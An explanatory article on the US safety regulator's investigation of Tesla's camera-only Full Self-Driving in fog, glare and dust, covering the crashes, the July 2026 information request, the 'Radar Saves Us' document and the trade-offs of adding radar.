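A car that has stopped is not necessarily safe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which a Tesla came to a complete stop in a live freeway lane at night. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. According to Tesla's filings, a driver assistance system was engaged in each car. Tesla blacked out the accounts of what happened, so the cases are not evidence of a sensor fault.

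Pulling over first would be better, but the car would need some view of the hard shoulder. A second sensor too crude for normal driving could still be useful, since it would only have to get the car off the road. A car with no working sensors has to rely on its last sensor readings. Hard braking from 108 km/h takes 4.3 seconds and 64 metres, so a car that had just detected 100 metres of empty road could stop within that distance, provided nothing moved into its path.

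A car can hand over only to a person who is ready to drive and has the controls to do it. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A passenger therefore can't take over in the usual way if the cameras fail. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of these cars in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that they meet federal standards, though the audit isn't about poor visibility.

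### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone to sense the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating it on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-01*. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

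On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. It issued two summaries that day, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one closing the first phase and one opening the second. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and was about to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

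Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. The system is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check for consistency over time might in principle flag a vehicle that FSD had lost, but not one it never detected.

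Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

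In these documents, NHTSA says the incident data "raise concerns" but does not conclude that the cars are defective. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, from March 2026, goes further and presents the failure to warn drivers as an agency finding. Without the number of miles driven in fog, glare and dust, the nine crashes are weak evidence of how often the system fails, and the count itself is uncertain because Tesla has difficulty identifying crashes.

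The alleged defect is also narrower than much of the press coverage suggests. It is the failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, not the lack of radar. A camera-only car would avoid the defect if it noticed fog early and warned its driver in time, and having radar would not prevent it if the software relied on the camera and missed the fog.

### The July 2026 request

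On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covering nearly every step of detection and fallback. NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, to alert the driver after that, and to disengage after the alert. For each crash, it asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asked about any braking or steering that the car performs before the system disengages.

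A crash counts for the investigation if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 450 metres. The crash therefore still counts if the system handed control to the driver at the last moment.

NHTSA asked Tesla several questions about two pieces of its software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requested the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether that had changed the rate of missed cases, which is the same trade-off as in the threshold example above. Another question was about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but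 drivers are also more likely to miss a real one.

The agency also wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including the claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate.

Most of the press attention went to the fourth request, about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had supplied it during the first phase, and NHTSA now asked for the related messages, test records and technical reports. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown,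 but says it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. The title alone doesn't support that conclusion. *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, points out that the title could be ironic or refer to one specific technical scenario.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. According to Electrek, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall. Much of the evidence may stay secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to protect the marked parts of its earlier answers "in perpetuity", including details of how FSD works in reduced visibility, arguing that competitors would benefit from them. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator, which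 approved FSD in April 2026, also withheld its reasoning as commercial secrets, and that an EU-wide vote is expected in October.

### Whether cameras are enough

Musk argues that radar added more noise than information. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), he wrote in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution. In messages published by Electrek, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's editor disputes this and had pointed him to some such radars.

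The argument about noise is partly right. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with one of 3 metres, and that the errors are independent. A plain average of the two has a typical error of 1.6 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. The best weights, 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar, reduce the error to 0.95 metres, a very small gain for an extra sensor that a manufacturer has to buy, calibrate and maintain. Real radars also produce errors that aren't random, such as reflections that look like objects.

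If fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres and the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the combined error is 9 metres, only slightly better than the camera alone. If the system detects the fog and adjusts the weights, the error falls to 2.9 metres. Most of the benefit of a second sensor in bad weather therefore depends on detecting that the first has degraded. The second sensor can help detect this. Even if a radar is too coarse to steer by, a strong echo from a road that looks empty in the camera image could be a reason for the car to slow down.

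Tesla's record of false braking is weak evidence for or against removing radar. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in 2022 into Tesla cars that slowed suddenly by 10 to 20 mph with nothing in front of them. If radar had been the main cause, complaints should have fallen when Tesla removed it. They rose, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, a report on CarComplaints.com, but they also rose after Tesla announced a related recall, which may have prompted more drivers to complain. NHTSA closed the case after software updates reduced the problem to 45 incidents in 2024 and 19 in 2025, so better software can evidently reduce false braking a great deal without radar.

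In April 2025 Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it couldn't recover detail from pixels that had reached their maximum value, or light that fog or dust had blocked before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

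Jalopnik argues that a car should use sensors that perceive more than people can, and says that conditions like these have little effect on radar or lidar. This overstates lidar's reliability, since fog and dust impair it too. The comparison with human eyes suggests that vision can be enough to drive as well as people do, but people also crash in fog and glare, and a car with a second sensor might do better.

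Experiments from 2026 provide stronger evidence for using lidar in some conditions than in others. In the weather tests by Zhang and colleagues, a detector with cameras and lidar kept most of its performance in simulated darkness, but the fusion detectors did poorly in heavy simulated snow. The off-road robot MAMMOTH collided less than half as often with a colour camera and lidar as with the colour camera alone, but it moves slowly, so those rates don't apply to a car on a motorway.

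None of these experiments tested radar on a car in real fog or glare, which is the comparison that matters most for Tesla. Some of the missing data may be in Tesla's answers to NHTSA. In its July request, NHTSA asked how far away each version of FSD since 2020, with whatever sensors it used, can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.
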